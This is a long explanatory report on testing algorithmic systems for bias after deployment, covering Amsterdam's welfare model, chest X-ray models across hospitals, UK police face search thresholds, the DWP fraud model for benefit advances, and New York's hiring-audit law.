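Precision also changes with the base rate. A system that catches 80 percent of mistakes and wrongly flags 10 percent of correct applications has a precision of 89 percent if half of all applications contain a mistake. If only 7 percent do, its precision is 38 percent. A test on files from past investigations, where mistakes are common, will therefore greatly overstate the system's precision on ordinary applicants.

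The link between the inputs and the outcome can also change. If a city raises its limit on savings, applicants with €8,000 in the bank may become eligible, but the model will still flag them as suspicious. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) stress in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* that whether a fairness repair still works after a shift depends on the kind of shift, and they propose statistical tests to identify it. If only the mix of applicants has changed, the owner may be able to reweight the data, but if the rules have changed, the old labels are wrong and the owner needs new ones.

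A system's own decisions can also distort the data later used to judge it. Suppose two districts each have mistakes in 10 percent of applications, but past investigators checked more applications in the first, so the records show 60 mistakes there and 40 in the second. If the city divides its next 1,000 investigations in the same proportion, it will find another 60 and 40, and the new data will seem to confirm the old. If it sends all 1,000 to the first district, the totals become 160 and 40. This effect is unlikely to explain what happened in Amsterdam, because the pilot was short and the published accounts don't mention any retraining during it.

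### What happens when a model moves to another hospital?

Medical imaging provides better evidence than any single pilot because researchers can test the same model on X-rays from several hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. The four tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, and the absence of any finding. For each task, they varied the technical settings and used six training methods, several of which aim to reduce unfairness. They then tested the models on five datasets from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

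They measured fairness as the difference between groups in the rate of the error most likely to delay treatment. For the three conditions, that error was a false negative. For "no finding", it was a false positive, which means the model has labelled a sick patient healthy.

On the Boston data, several methods closed the gaps with little loss of accuracy. At the other hospitals, the most accurate models from Boston generally remained the most accurate, but the fairest did not reliably remain the fairest. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a task and a characteristic such as age or race. In five of them, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. The correlation between the two was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs when comparing age groups, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung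 when comparing combined groups of sex and race.

In one case, a model from California that predicted "no finding" had nearly the same false positive rate for women and men. On the Boston data, the rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. A release test in California could not have shown this, however many patients it included.

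Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model when the developer has data from only one hospital. They measured how easily another program could work out patients' race, sex or age from the model's internal representation of an X-ray. Models that revealed less of this information tended to be fairer at other hospitals than models chosen for the smallest fairness gap in Boston. This result is an average, so a hospital still has to test the model on its own patients.

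Later work suggests that the threshold is often the main problem. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two US hospitals that record patients' race. They set each model's threshold to catch 80 percent of positive cases in a separate set of images, then applied that threshold to everyone. Within each hospital, no model showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. But false positive rates differed significantly between races for 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gap between the races with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

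This pattern arises if a model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall. A shared threshold then produces more false alarms in that group, and usually fewer missed cases. The result held for another 299 models, including some that the researchers had trained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, so balanced training data did not solve the problem. A hospital could therefore check its threshold before paying for a new model, but Lotfinia and colleagues did not test whether changing the threshold would help. Their test at the first hospital could also reliably detect only AUC differences of about 0.08 or more, so smaller differences in ranking may exist.

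The study also shows why a test that mixes patients from different hospitals can mislead. When the researchers pooled all patients, the median racial gap in false positives was 21 per 100, and 40 of the 117 models showed a significant difference in AUC. All the Hispanic patients in the test came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients from the other, so part of the apparent racial gap was a difference between hospitals.

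Few developers check for such effects. Of 78 studies of AI for fetal ultrasound, 27 tested their model at an outside centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points, according to *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026). Only 11 compared groups of patients, and none had set a fairness limit in advance. HealthDay (2026) reports a similar gap among products on the market, where only 2.5 percent of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US regulator were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time.

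### How do gaps change over the years?

A system can also become unfair in the same place where its owner tested it. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained three models on operations that US veterans' hospitals had performed in 2013. The models predicted death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days. They then measured the models' performance every three months on nearly 1.6 million operations from 2014 to 2023.

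The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but its accuracy fell faster for Black patients, so the gap widened. The readmission model's overall performance also declined, but its racial gap in accuracy stayed stable. The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three models. An owner who monitors only overall accuracy could not tell whether a gap had widened or stayed stable.

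Davis and colleagues also ran versions of the models that were updated whenever their predictions stopped matching outcomes in the whole population. For readmission, the updates brought the gap in accuracy between women and men back to about its original size. For deaths, they only slowed the gap's growth, and for pneumonia they made no difference to it. They improved the pneumonia model for both Black and white patients but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

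The pneumonia model's gap between men and women also shrank at one point, but only because its risk estimates became less reliable for men while staying about the same for women. Updating the model helped men more than women, and the gap returned. Monitoring should therefore cover each group's results as well as the difference between them. The study was exploratory and involved many comparisons, and women accounted for only 9 percent of the operations, so the individual trends are less certain than the general finding that gaps change over time.

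Such a change can be hard to explain. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona's employment agency, where staff used commercial software to search for candidates and then chose the shortlists. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between the shares of men and women on shortlists fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, although there was no record of anyone retraining the software or trying to reduce the gap.

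Over the same period, the overall share of candidates who were shortlisted fell from about 18 to 9 percent. If the ratio between men's and women's shortlisting rates had stayed the same, this alone would have halved the gap to about 3.3 points. The rest of the change could have come from the candidates, the software or the staff, and the agency's records are not enough to separate these causes. Galdón-Clavell concludes that owners need continuous evaluation. Her employer, Eticas, is an auditing firm and may benefit from this advice, but the figures show that a test in 2017 would have been a poor guide to 2022.

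### Do human reviewers correct the system?

Public bodies often answer concerns about bias by pointing out that a person reviews every flag. That review helps only if reviewers can recognise the system's mistakes and do so equally well for every group.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked workers on an online platform to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested before trial, and showed some of them a computer's risk estimate. Those who saw the estimate still made worse predictions than the computer alone, and participants could not judge well how accurate they or the computer had been. Seeing the estimates also led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. This shows that people can add a racial disparity when they use a system's advice, but the results may not carry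 over to a courtroom, because the participants were not judges and their answers affected nobody.

Uneven reviewing also distorts the data that an owner needs for monitoring. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 applicants in each of two groups, and reviewers recognise 80 of these mistakes in group A but only 50 in group B. The records will then show fewer false positives in group B, so the system will seem to treat that group better, even though 50 people in group B suffer from an unnoticed mistake, compared with 20 in group A. The owner needs an independent recheck of a sample of files to discover this.

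Amsterdam's instructions and training were a sensible precaution, but the published results do not show how often staff overruled the model for each group. In Barcelona, staff did not record the search terms they used or their reasons for leaving candidates out.

### What can trials and monitoring detect?

An owner can run the system without using its results, try it on a limited number of real cases, or monitor it throughout its use. Each method can detect different problems:

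| | Changes in applicants or data | Uneven reviewing by staff | Feedback from the system's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Yes, while it runs | No | No |
| Pilot on live cases | Yes, while it runs | Yes, if someone rechecks a sample of decisions | Rarely, because it is too short |
| Monitoring | Yes, after some delay | Yes, if someone rechecks a sample of decisions | Yes, if the sample includes unflagged cases |

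In a silent trial, the system processes new cases as they arrive, but the people making the decisions do not see its output. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts whether a baby's swollen kidney has an obstruction. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the babies' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. Because the first trial was silent, no patient's treatment had depended on the faulty version.

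Amsterdam's first test also had no consequences for applicants, but it used applications that were a few weeks to a year old. A silent trial of the repaired model in early 2023 might have revealed the reversal before any applicant was investigated because of the model. Staff would still have had to check the flagged applications, and the trial could not have shown how they would behave when they relied on the model.

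There is no standard way to run a silent trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review that found large differences in how hospitals conduct these trials and what they measure. An owner can therefore report a successful trial without having compared the system's performance across groups. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends measuring performance by subgroup during the silent trial, and testing whether doctors trust the system too much later, when they can see its output.

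A pilot tests the system and its users together. Amsterdam's pilot was useful because it revealed the problem after nearly 1,600 applications instead of after several years. But it would have been more informative if the city had randomly assigned applications to the model or to caseworkers. Both would then have screened similar people in the same months, and the city could have seen whether the new gaps appeared only in the model's screening.

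The pilot was also too small to show that the model was fair. With an error rate of 10 percent and a tolerance of 2 percentage points, an equivalence test needs about 3,900 applicants with correct applications in each of two groups. At 1,600 applications in three months, Amsterdam would have needed at least 15 months to reach that number, even if the groups were equal in size and every application was correct. De Koning's request for another year was therefore statistically reasonable, although applicants would have borne the risk of an unfair model in the meantime.

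Monitoring is the only one of these methods that can detect slow changes. Some warning signs appear at once, such as a sudden rise in the share of one group that the system flags. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, produced 43 percent more alerts, and its users temporarily switched it off. Error rates take longer to measure because someone first has to establish the true outcomes, including for a random sample of people the system did not flag.

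Frequent checks also produce false alarms, just as testing many groups does. If an owner tests a fair system every month at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 percent. Making each test stricter reduces false alarms, but the owner will then take longer to notice a real problem. One compromise is to investigate after a monthly alarm and suspend the system only if a larger sample confirms the gap. For systems that can cause serious harm quickly, such as by stopping someone's benefits, it is safer to suspend first and investigate afterwards.

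Someone also needs the authority to act on the results. In 2022, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* raised the question of whether and when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool. Four years later, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* still found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice. An owner can at least decide before release what fairness gap will lead to the system's suspension and who can suspend it.

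The owner also needs another way to make decisions while the system is switched off. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, even though it had found that their screening was biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but postponed it several times.

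## What happens when a check finds a gap in a system already in use?

Amsterdam could return to its caseworkers after a three-month pilot. Stopping is harder when staff have relied on a system for years. Two British public bodies faced this problem after testing systems already in use. The police learned that their face-search software made more false matches for women, Black people and younger people. They tightened its settings but loosened them again the following month. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found that its model for detecting fraud in benefit advances referred some groups far more often than others. It kept the model running and promised to retrain it.

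### How do the police search for a face?

Detectives can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, with custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results, the database holds about 19 million of these photographs, and forces run around 25,000 searches a month. Software from Cognitec scores how similar each stored face is to the picture and lists the best matches. A trained operator looks through the list, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms.

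The police can set a face-match threshold, so that the list includes only faces that score above it. To measure how often the software then finds the right people and how often it returns strangers, a tester runs some searches for people whose photograph is in the database and others for people whose photograph is not:

true positive identification rate = searches that return the right person / searches for people in the database

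false positive identification rate = searches that return anyone at all / searches for people not in the database

The second rate counts searches, so a search that returns 50 wrong faces counts once. A false positive in a benefits system harms the person being assessed, whereas a false match does not directly affect the person in the search picture. It harms a stranger whose custody photograph appears on the list and who may become a suspect. Most of the wrong faces belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so a high rate for pictures of Black women mainly puts other Black women at risk.

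### What did the laboratory find?

The Home Office commissioned the test in winter 2023, about ten years after the police began using face search on the database. The test, reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used pictures of 401 volunteers, most from agencies for actors and extras and the rest young police cadets. Researchers added these to about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between women and men and between Asian, Black and white people. They ran 3,513 searches for people in this test database and 3,914 for people who were not in it.

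With no threshold, the software put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared in the false positives, and they depended heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
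| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the rate for Black men was only 0.4 percent, so a comparison of Black and white people would have understated the problem for Black women. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2 percent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 percent for those aged 42 and over.

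News coverage stressed that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. This ratio applies only at the 0.80 setting and is very uncertain. The test included roughly 1,600 false-positive searches with white faces, so a rate of 0.04 percent probably reflects a single false match. The rate for Black women is based on 60 people, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 15 percent. But there is clearly a large gap. At the 0.70 setting, the ratio falls to about five, while the difference between the two rates grows to 57 percentage points.

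A stricter threshold makes the software miss more correct matches, and the miss rate also differs between groups. At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found the right person in 98 percent of searches for Asian people, 91 percent for white people and 87 percent for Black people. The laboratory believes a missed match has little impact on the person in the picture, although it may matter a great deal to the victim of a crime.

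The effect on the public also depends on whose pictures the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as false top matches, at a threshold of 0.70, if the people in the pictures had the same demographic mix as those the police arrest. Black women made up about 1 percent of arrests but would account for 9 percent of false top matches, while white men made up 69 percent of arrests but would account for 29 percent. White men would still receive the most false matches because the police would search for so many of them.

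### Why did the police reverse the stricter threshold?

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey use documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council to reconstruct how police chiefs responded to the problem. In September 2024, long before the public knew, the chiefs learned from a review by the laboratory that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

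The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and gender, but wrote that it "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Pete Fussey, a professor who used to review the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology was useful only if its users accepted racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and pointed out that false matches also waste police time.

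The fall from 56 to 14 percent means that 42 of every 100 searches stopped returning a possible match, but it doesn't measure how many of those 42 lists had contained the right person. The police lost many good leads if 30 had, but mostly lists of strangers if only three had. In the laboratory, moving the setting from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7 correct matches in every 100, which suggests a modest loss, but the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear and well framed. A blurred CCTV still may score low even against the right person, so the real loss was probably larger. Forces could have estimated it by following up a sample of the lost matches before asking for the old setting back.

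The police also had options in between. In the laboratory's test, a setting of 0.85 gave a false positive rate of 1.2 percent for Black women, and the software still found 97 percent of the right people. They could also have kept the strict setting for routine offences and allowed a looser one, with extra checks, for murders or missing children.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. But the Home Office has said that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower come close to that rate. The police were therefore probably using a setting with large gaps between groups. The Home Office described these gaps as a problem in "a limited set of circumstances".

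False positive rates in actual use may be higher than those in the test, because the police database has about 100 times as many photographs, and each additional face is another chance of a false match.

Few people outside the police and the Home Office knew about the decision, so few could question it. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, in late November 2025, and was disappointed, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. That same year, the police inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and not to close any investigation without checking pictures against the available databases, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025).

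### Is the replacement fair?

The Home Office chose to replace the software through an open competition, which another company, Idemia, won. It could have tried an update first, since the police version dates from 2020 and Cognitec has released several newer ones, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the test with the same volunteers and pictures. On Idemia's scoring scale, which is different, no wrong face scored above 3,051 and no right face scored below 3,981. With any threshold between those values, the software found everyone who was in the database and returned no match for anyone who was not, so there was no difference between groups.

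Outside that range, differences returned. With a threshold low enough to give an overall false positive rate of 5 percent, the rate was 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.2 percent for white women, though the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. With a very high threshold, the software missed Black women more often than Black men.

Idemia's new software still looks much fairer than Cognitec's when the two have similar overall false positive rates. At an overall rate of 2.0 percent, Idemia's false positive rates were 1.5 percent for white people, 2.4 percent for Black people and 3.8 percent for Black women. At an overall rate of 2.7 percent, Cognitec's rates for the same groups were 0.04, 5.5 and 9.9 percent.

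The software could still make false matches in use despite its perfect score in this test. The laboratory ran roughly 590 false-positive searches with pictures of Black women. If the true rate for them were 0.05 percent, a test of this size would find no false matches about three times in four. In a database 100 times larger, that rate could rise to around 5 percent if each added photograph carried an independent chance of a false match. Pictures in real use will also be of lower quality than those in the test. The test is therefore not enough to support the Home Office's announcement in November 2026 that the software was "without bias".

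The setting can also still change. In a separate *Summary* (2025) on the new software, the Home Office promises to monitor its accuracy and fairness in use, but leaves changes to the national settings to the police "as a matter of operational policy". If the right threshold for clear photographs produces too few leads from blurred ones, police forces may again ask for a lower threshold. An agreed limit on the gap between groups would make it harder to grant that request.

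### What did inspectors find, and what will the law require?

While the old software stays in use, the Home Office and the police rely on human review to prevent harm. After the test, they reissued training and guidance and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use face search. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

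The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence and that they must make further enquiries before acting on it. Some did not always look for enough other evidence, and in a small number of cases officers acted inappropriately because they had relied too heavily on a match. Users also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors confirmed that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

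The argument for keeping the lower threshold relied on human review to catch false matches, and these findings weaken it. The inspectors did not report that such failures were common, and the police chiefs' lead on facial recognition welcomed their acknowledgement of the technology's "exciting possibilities". But Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch warned that people could become suspects without knowing why, because police do not always record their searches. Without those records, a low number of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that human review works.

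Forces have continued to run searches on a large scale. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectorate as counting 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74 percent of which returned at least one possible match. If those figures are right, forces were getting matches far more often than under the strict setting of 2024.

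The same month, the government announced a new legal framework in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Any technology that law enforcement uses would have to undergo rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. If a force breaks the rules, a new watchdog could ask a court to stop it from using a technology. The announcement does not set a maximum gap or specify what a force must do if a system already in use fails the test. A planned code of practice could address both points.

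These rules still need legislation. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) describes them as high-level proposals. The replacement software will be available to forces only from 2027. By then, forces will have run well over half a million searches since the police chiefs learned about the bias.

### How did the benefits department test its fraud model?

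Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age, and new claimants can ask for an advance if they need money quickly. In 2024–25 the Department for Work and Pensions paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. A machine-learning model scores the requests for fraud risk and refers those with the highest scores to an employee, who approves or refuses them. The employee does not see the score or know that the model made the referral.

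For DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), analysts compared groups on the share of requests that the model referred (its selection rate) and the share of those referrals that ended in a refusal (which the department treats as its precision). They divided each group's figure by that of the largest group and, using a version of the four-fifths rule, called a difference notable if the ratio fell below 0.80 or above 1.25.

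| Group (compared with) | Referred | Referral upheld | Referred, then approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.3 |
| Aged 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | 0.9 |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 4.0 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

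The last column is not in the department's assessment. It estimates how likely members of each group were, relative to the comparison group, to have a request referred and then approved. It assumes that employees upheld half of the referrals in each comparison group. If q is that share, the formula is

referral ratio × (1 − upheld ratio × q) / (1 − q)

For claimants aged 55 to 65, this gives 2.80 × 0.71 / 0.5, or about 4.0. If employees upheld only a fifth of the referrals in the comparison group, the result would be about 3.1. Claimants over 65 were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44. The department advises caution with that figure because claimants over 65 made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

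Age was the only characteristic the department measured that it considered protected. Claimants can answer questions about their ethnicity, disability and other characteristics, but too few of those the model referred had done so to meet the department's 70 percent minimum. The department also compared results by nationality, which it said the law does not protect. That is surprising, because section 9 of the Equality Act defines race to include nationality.

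The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", although it had no measurement to support this for most protected characteristics. It had good reason not to trust a survey that few people answered, but it should then have described the risk to ethnic minorities or disabled people as unknown.

### Is a higher referral rate fair if the referrals are right?

The department does not expect the model to refer every group equally often, because fraud is not evenly spread across claims. It accepts a higher referral rate for a group if those referrals are also more likely to be right. The results met this standard for claimants aged 16 to 24 but not for those aged 55 to 65. The department adds that a high fraud rate in a group doesn't mean its members are dishonest, since fraudsters can lie about their circumstances, for example by inventing a 22-year-old claimant.

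This reasoning resembles the outcome test, usually credited to the economist Gary Becker. If officials investigate one group on weaker evidence than they require for another, a larger share of their investigations of that group should find nothing. A lower success rate for one group is therefore a warning sign, while equal rates suggest that officials apply the same standard to everyone.

But the department's version is looser, requiring only that the two ratios fall on the same side of 1. Couples were slightly less likely than single claimants to be referred, and employees upheld their referrals only a quarter as often. Because both ratios were below 1, the department counted this as a good result. Under the outcome test, it would be a warning, since most referrals of couples must have been wrong. If employees upheld more than about 21 percent of referrals for single claimants, couples were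 also more likely than single claimants to be referred needlessly.

Non-UK nationals pass the outcome test, because employees upheld their referrals about as often as those of UK nationals. Still, equal precision doesn't prove equal treatment. Suppose each group has 1,000 claimants with the following risks of fraud:

| | UK nationals | Non-UK nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 100 people at 60% | 100 people at 80% |
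| Medium risk | 100 people at 40% | 100 people at 40% |
| Lowest risk | 800 people at 5% | 800 people at 5% |

The model refers everyone who scores above 50 percent, but it scores non-UK nationals 15 points too high. It refers 100 UK nationals, of whom 60 are committing fraud, and 200 non-UK nationals, of whom 120 are committing fraud. Precision is 60 percent in both groups, and non-UK nationals are twice as likely to be referred, much as in the department's results. Yet the model refers non-UK nationals with a 40 percent risk but not UK nationals with the same risk.

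The test can also fail a fair model. With accurate scores, the model in this example would refer 100 people from each group, and precision would be 60 percent for UK nationals and 80 percent for the others. The model would wrongly appear too strict with UK nationals under an outcome test. The cause is infra-marginality, which Corbett-Davies and Goel raised as a problem with error rates and which also affects precision. The department could check for this by comparing how often each group's referrals are upheld among claimants with the same score, especially those just above the threshold.

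Precision can also appear equal because of employees' decisions, since the department counts every refusal as a correct referral. Suppose the model refers 100 people from each group, and 50 of the UK nationals but only 35 of the others are committing fraud. If employees also refuse 15 honest non-UK nationals, perhaps because foreign documents are harder for them to verify, precision appears to be 50 percent in both groups. Hiding the score from employees keeps them from deferring to the model but doesn't prevent these mistakes. A second employee would have to recheck a sample of refusals to find them.

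Even a flawless outcome test would not show whether honest claimants in one group are referred more often than those in another. Non-UK nationals with valid requests were probably more than twice as likely to be referred as UK nationals with valid requests, unless a considerably larger share of non-UK nationals were honest. The department already sends employees a random sample of the requests that the model rated low-risk. If the sample is large enough, the department could use the results to estimate each group's false positive rate, which is the share of valid requests that are referred.

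### Should the department have switched the model off?

The department's strongest argument for continuing to use the model is that the alternatives were worse. It was unwilling to stop checking for fraud, and checking every request would delay everyone's payments. The model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as random selection, so the department would need to check nearly three times as many requests at random to find as much fraud. Claimants aged 35 to 44 were the age group least likely to be referred, so the average referral rate was at least as high as theirs. With nearly three times as many checks made at random, even claimants aged 55 to 65 would face at least as many as they do now.

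The harm also seems small in most cases. When the model referred a request and an employee approved it, the median delay was one day. A refused claimant can apply again, and a refusal does not automatically end the main benefit claim.

This defence has two weaknesses. A median delay does not show how long the slowest cases took, and a few extra days can be serious for someone who has asked for an advance because they have no money. The median also covers only approved requests. An honest claimant whom an employee wrongly refuses suffers the greatest harm, but the department counts that person as a success for the model.

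The department also had options other than random or universal checks. It could have suspended referrals of claimants aged 55 to 65 until it had a better model, and relied on its other fraud controls for them. Fraudsters might then have invented claimants of that age, and the department would have had to justify treating people differently by age. But a smaller temporary restriction, such as referring people in this group only if they had very high scores, might have avoided many needless checks at little cost. That cost is hard for an outsider to calculate, because the department's estimate of its losses from fraud and error in advances ranged from nothing to £60 million.

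The department decided to retrain the model and then repeat the fairness analysis. This was a sensible response to the results for older claimants, who were referred more often and whose referrals were less often correct. But the department presented retraining as normal maintenance and set no deadline or target for reducing the gaps. If the new model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 twice as often as those aged 35 to 44, down from 2.8 times, the department could call that an improvement without having decided whether the remaining gap was acceptable.

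### What made the two bodies carry on?

The public sector equality duty required both bodies to consider the effects on equality, and both recorded that they had done so. They responded differently mainly because they had different options. The police could reduce the gap at once by changing a setting, but forces immediately noticed that they were getting fewer leads. The Home Office therefore bought software that might reduce the gap without losing leads. DWP had built its model to detect a kind of fraud that changes over time and already retrained it regularly, so retraining was the easiest response.

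In both cases, the disadvantages of stopping were easier to see than those of continuing. Police forces could count the searches that no longer returned a match, and the department could compare the model's results with random checks. Neither had a comparable count of the innocent people officers had questioned or the honest claimants employees had refused. These people often had no way of knowing that software had played a part, so few of them could complain.

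Before release, the owner has to show that a system is fair enough to use, but once staff depend on it, anyone who wants to restrict it has to show that the harm outweighs the disruption. There is some reason for this, because suddenly withdrawing a useful tool can also hurt people, such as the victims of a crime that the police might have solved with it. But if owners can keep an unfair system because they have come to rely on it, they have a reason to release systems before testing them.

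An organisation can still stop using a system after a check finds a gap. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in the street, after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. This was easier than it would be for the police as a whole to give up searching the national database, because Essex was stopping only its own deployments. A false match in the street can also lead officers to stop someone within minutes, which leaves less time for a second check.

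An owner that cannot stop using a system immediately can at least limit how long its use continues. The police chiefs could have allowed the lower threshold for three months, required forces to record the result of every match, and restored the higher threshold unless the records showed that the extra leads justified the extra false matches. DWP could have set a similar deadline for its retraining. In both cases, someone outside the organisation should have approved any extension, because the forces and the department benefited from keeping their systems running.

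## How can a provider avoid or manipulate the test?

The Home Office and DWP both published test results that reflected badly on them. A company that sells or uses hiring software has more to lose from publishing bad results, since rejected applicants can sue. It might argue that a compulsory test does not apply to its system, keep a bad result private, or choose data that makes the system look fair. Much of the evidence on these tactics comes from New York City, which in July 2023 became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, under Local Law 144.

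### What does the New York law require?

Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor compares women with men, racial and ethnic groups with one another, and combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women and white men. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. For a tool that only scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio is either rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one.

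The median may not reflect how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 1. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 120 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.67.

The law requires an audit but sets no minimum ratio, so no result can block a tool's use. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 if it publishes the figure, although it may still lose a case under other discrimination laws. Publishing the figures is meant to lead job seekers to avoid biased tools and employers to buy fairer ones.

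### Why did so few employers publish an audit?

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the documents that the law requires. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, including 11 employers that had published both.

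The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched until November 2024 and found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

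A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look, or may have lawfully concluded that the city's rules don't cover its tool. Those rules apply only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers can properly consider themselves exempt if their managers play the predominant role in decisions. It also describes state bills that would close this gap and let applicants sue the software's developers too.

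Two employers could use identical software, and only one of them would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no report cannot tell a lawful exemption from a violation. An inspector would also struggle to check how much weight managers give to a score. For example, a recruiter with a ranked list of 2,000 applications may read only the top of it, whatever the company's policy is.

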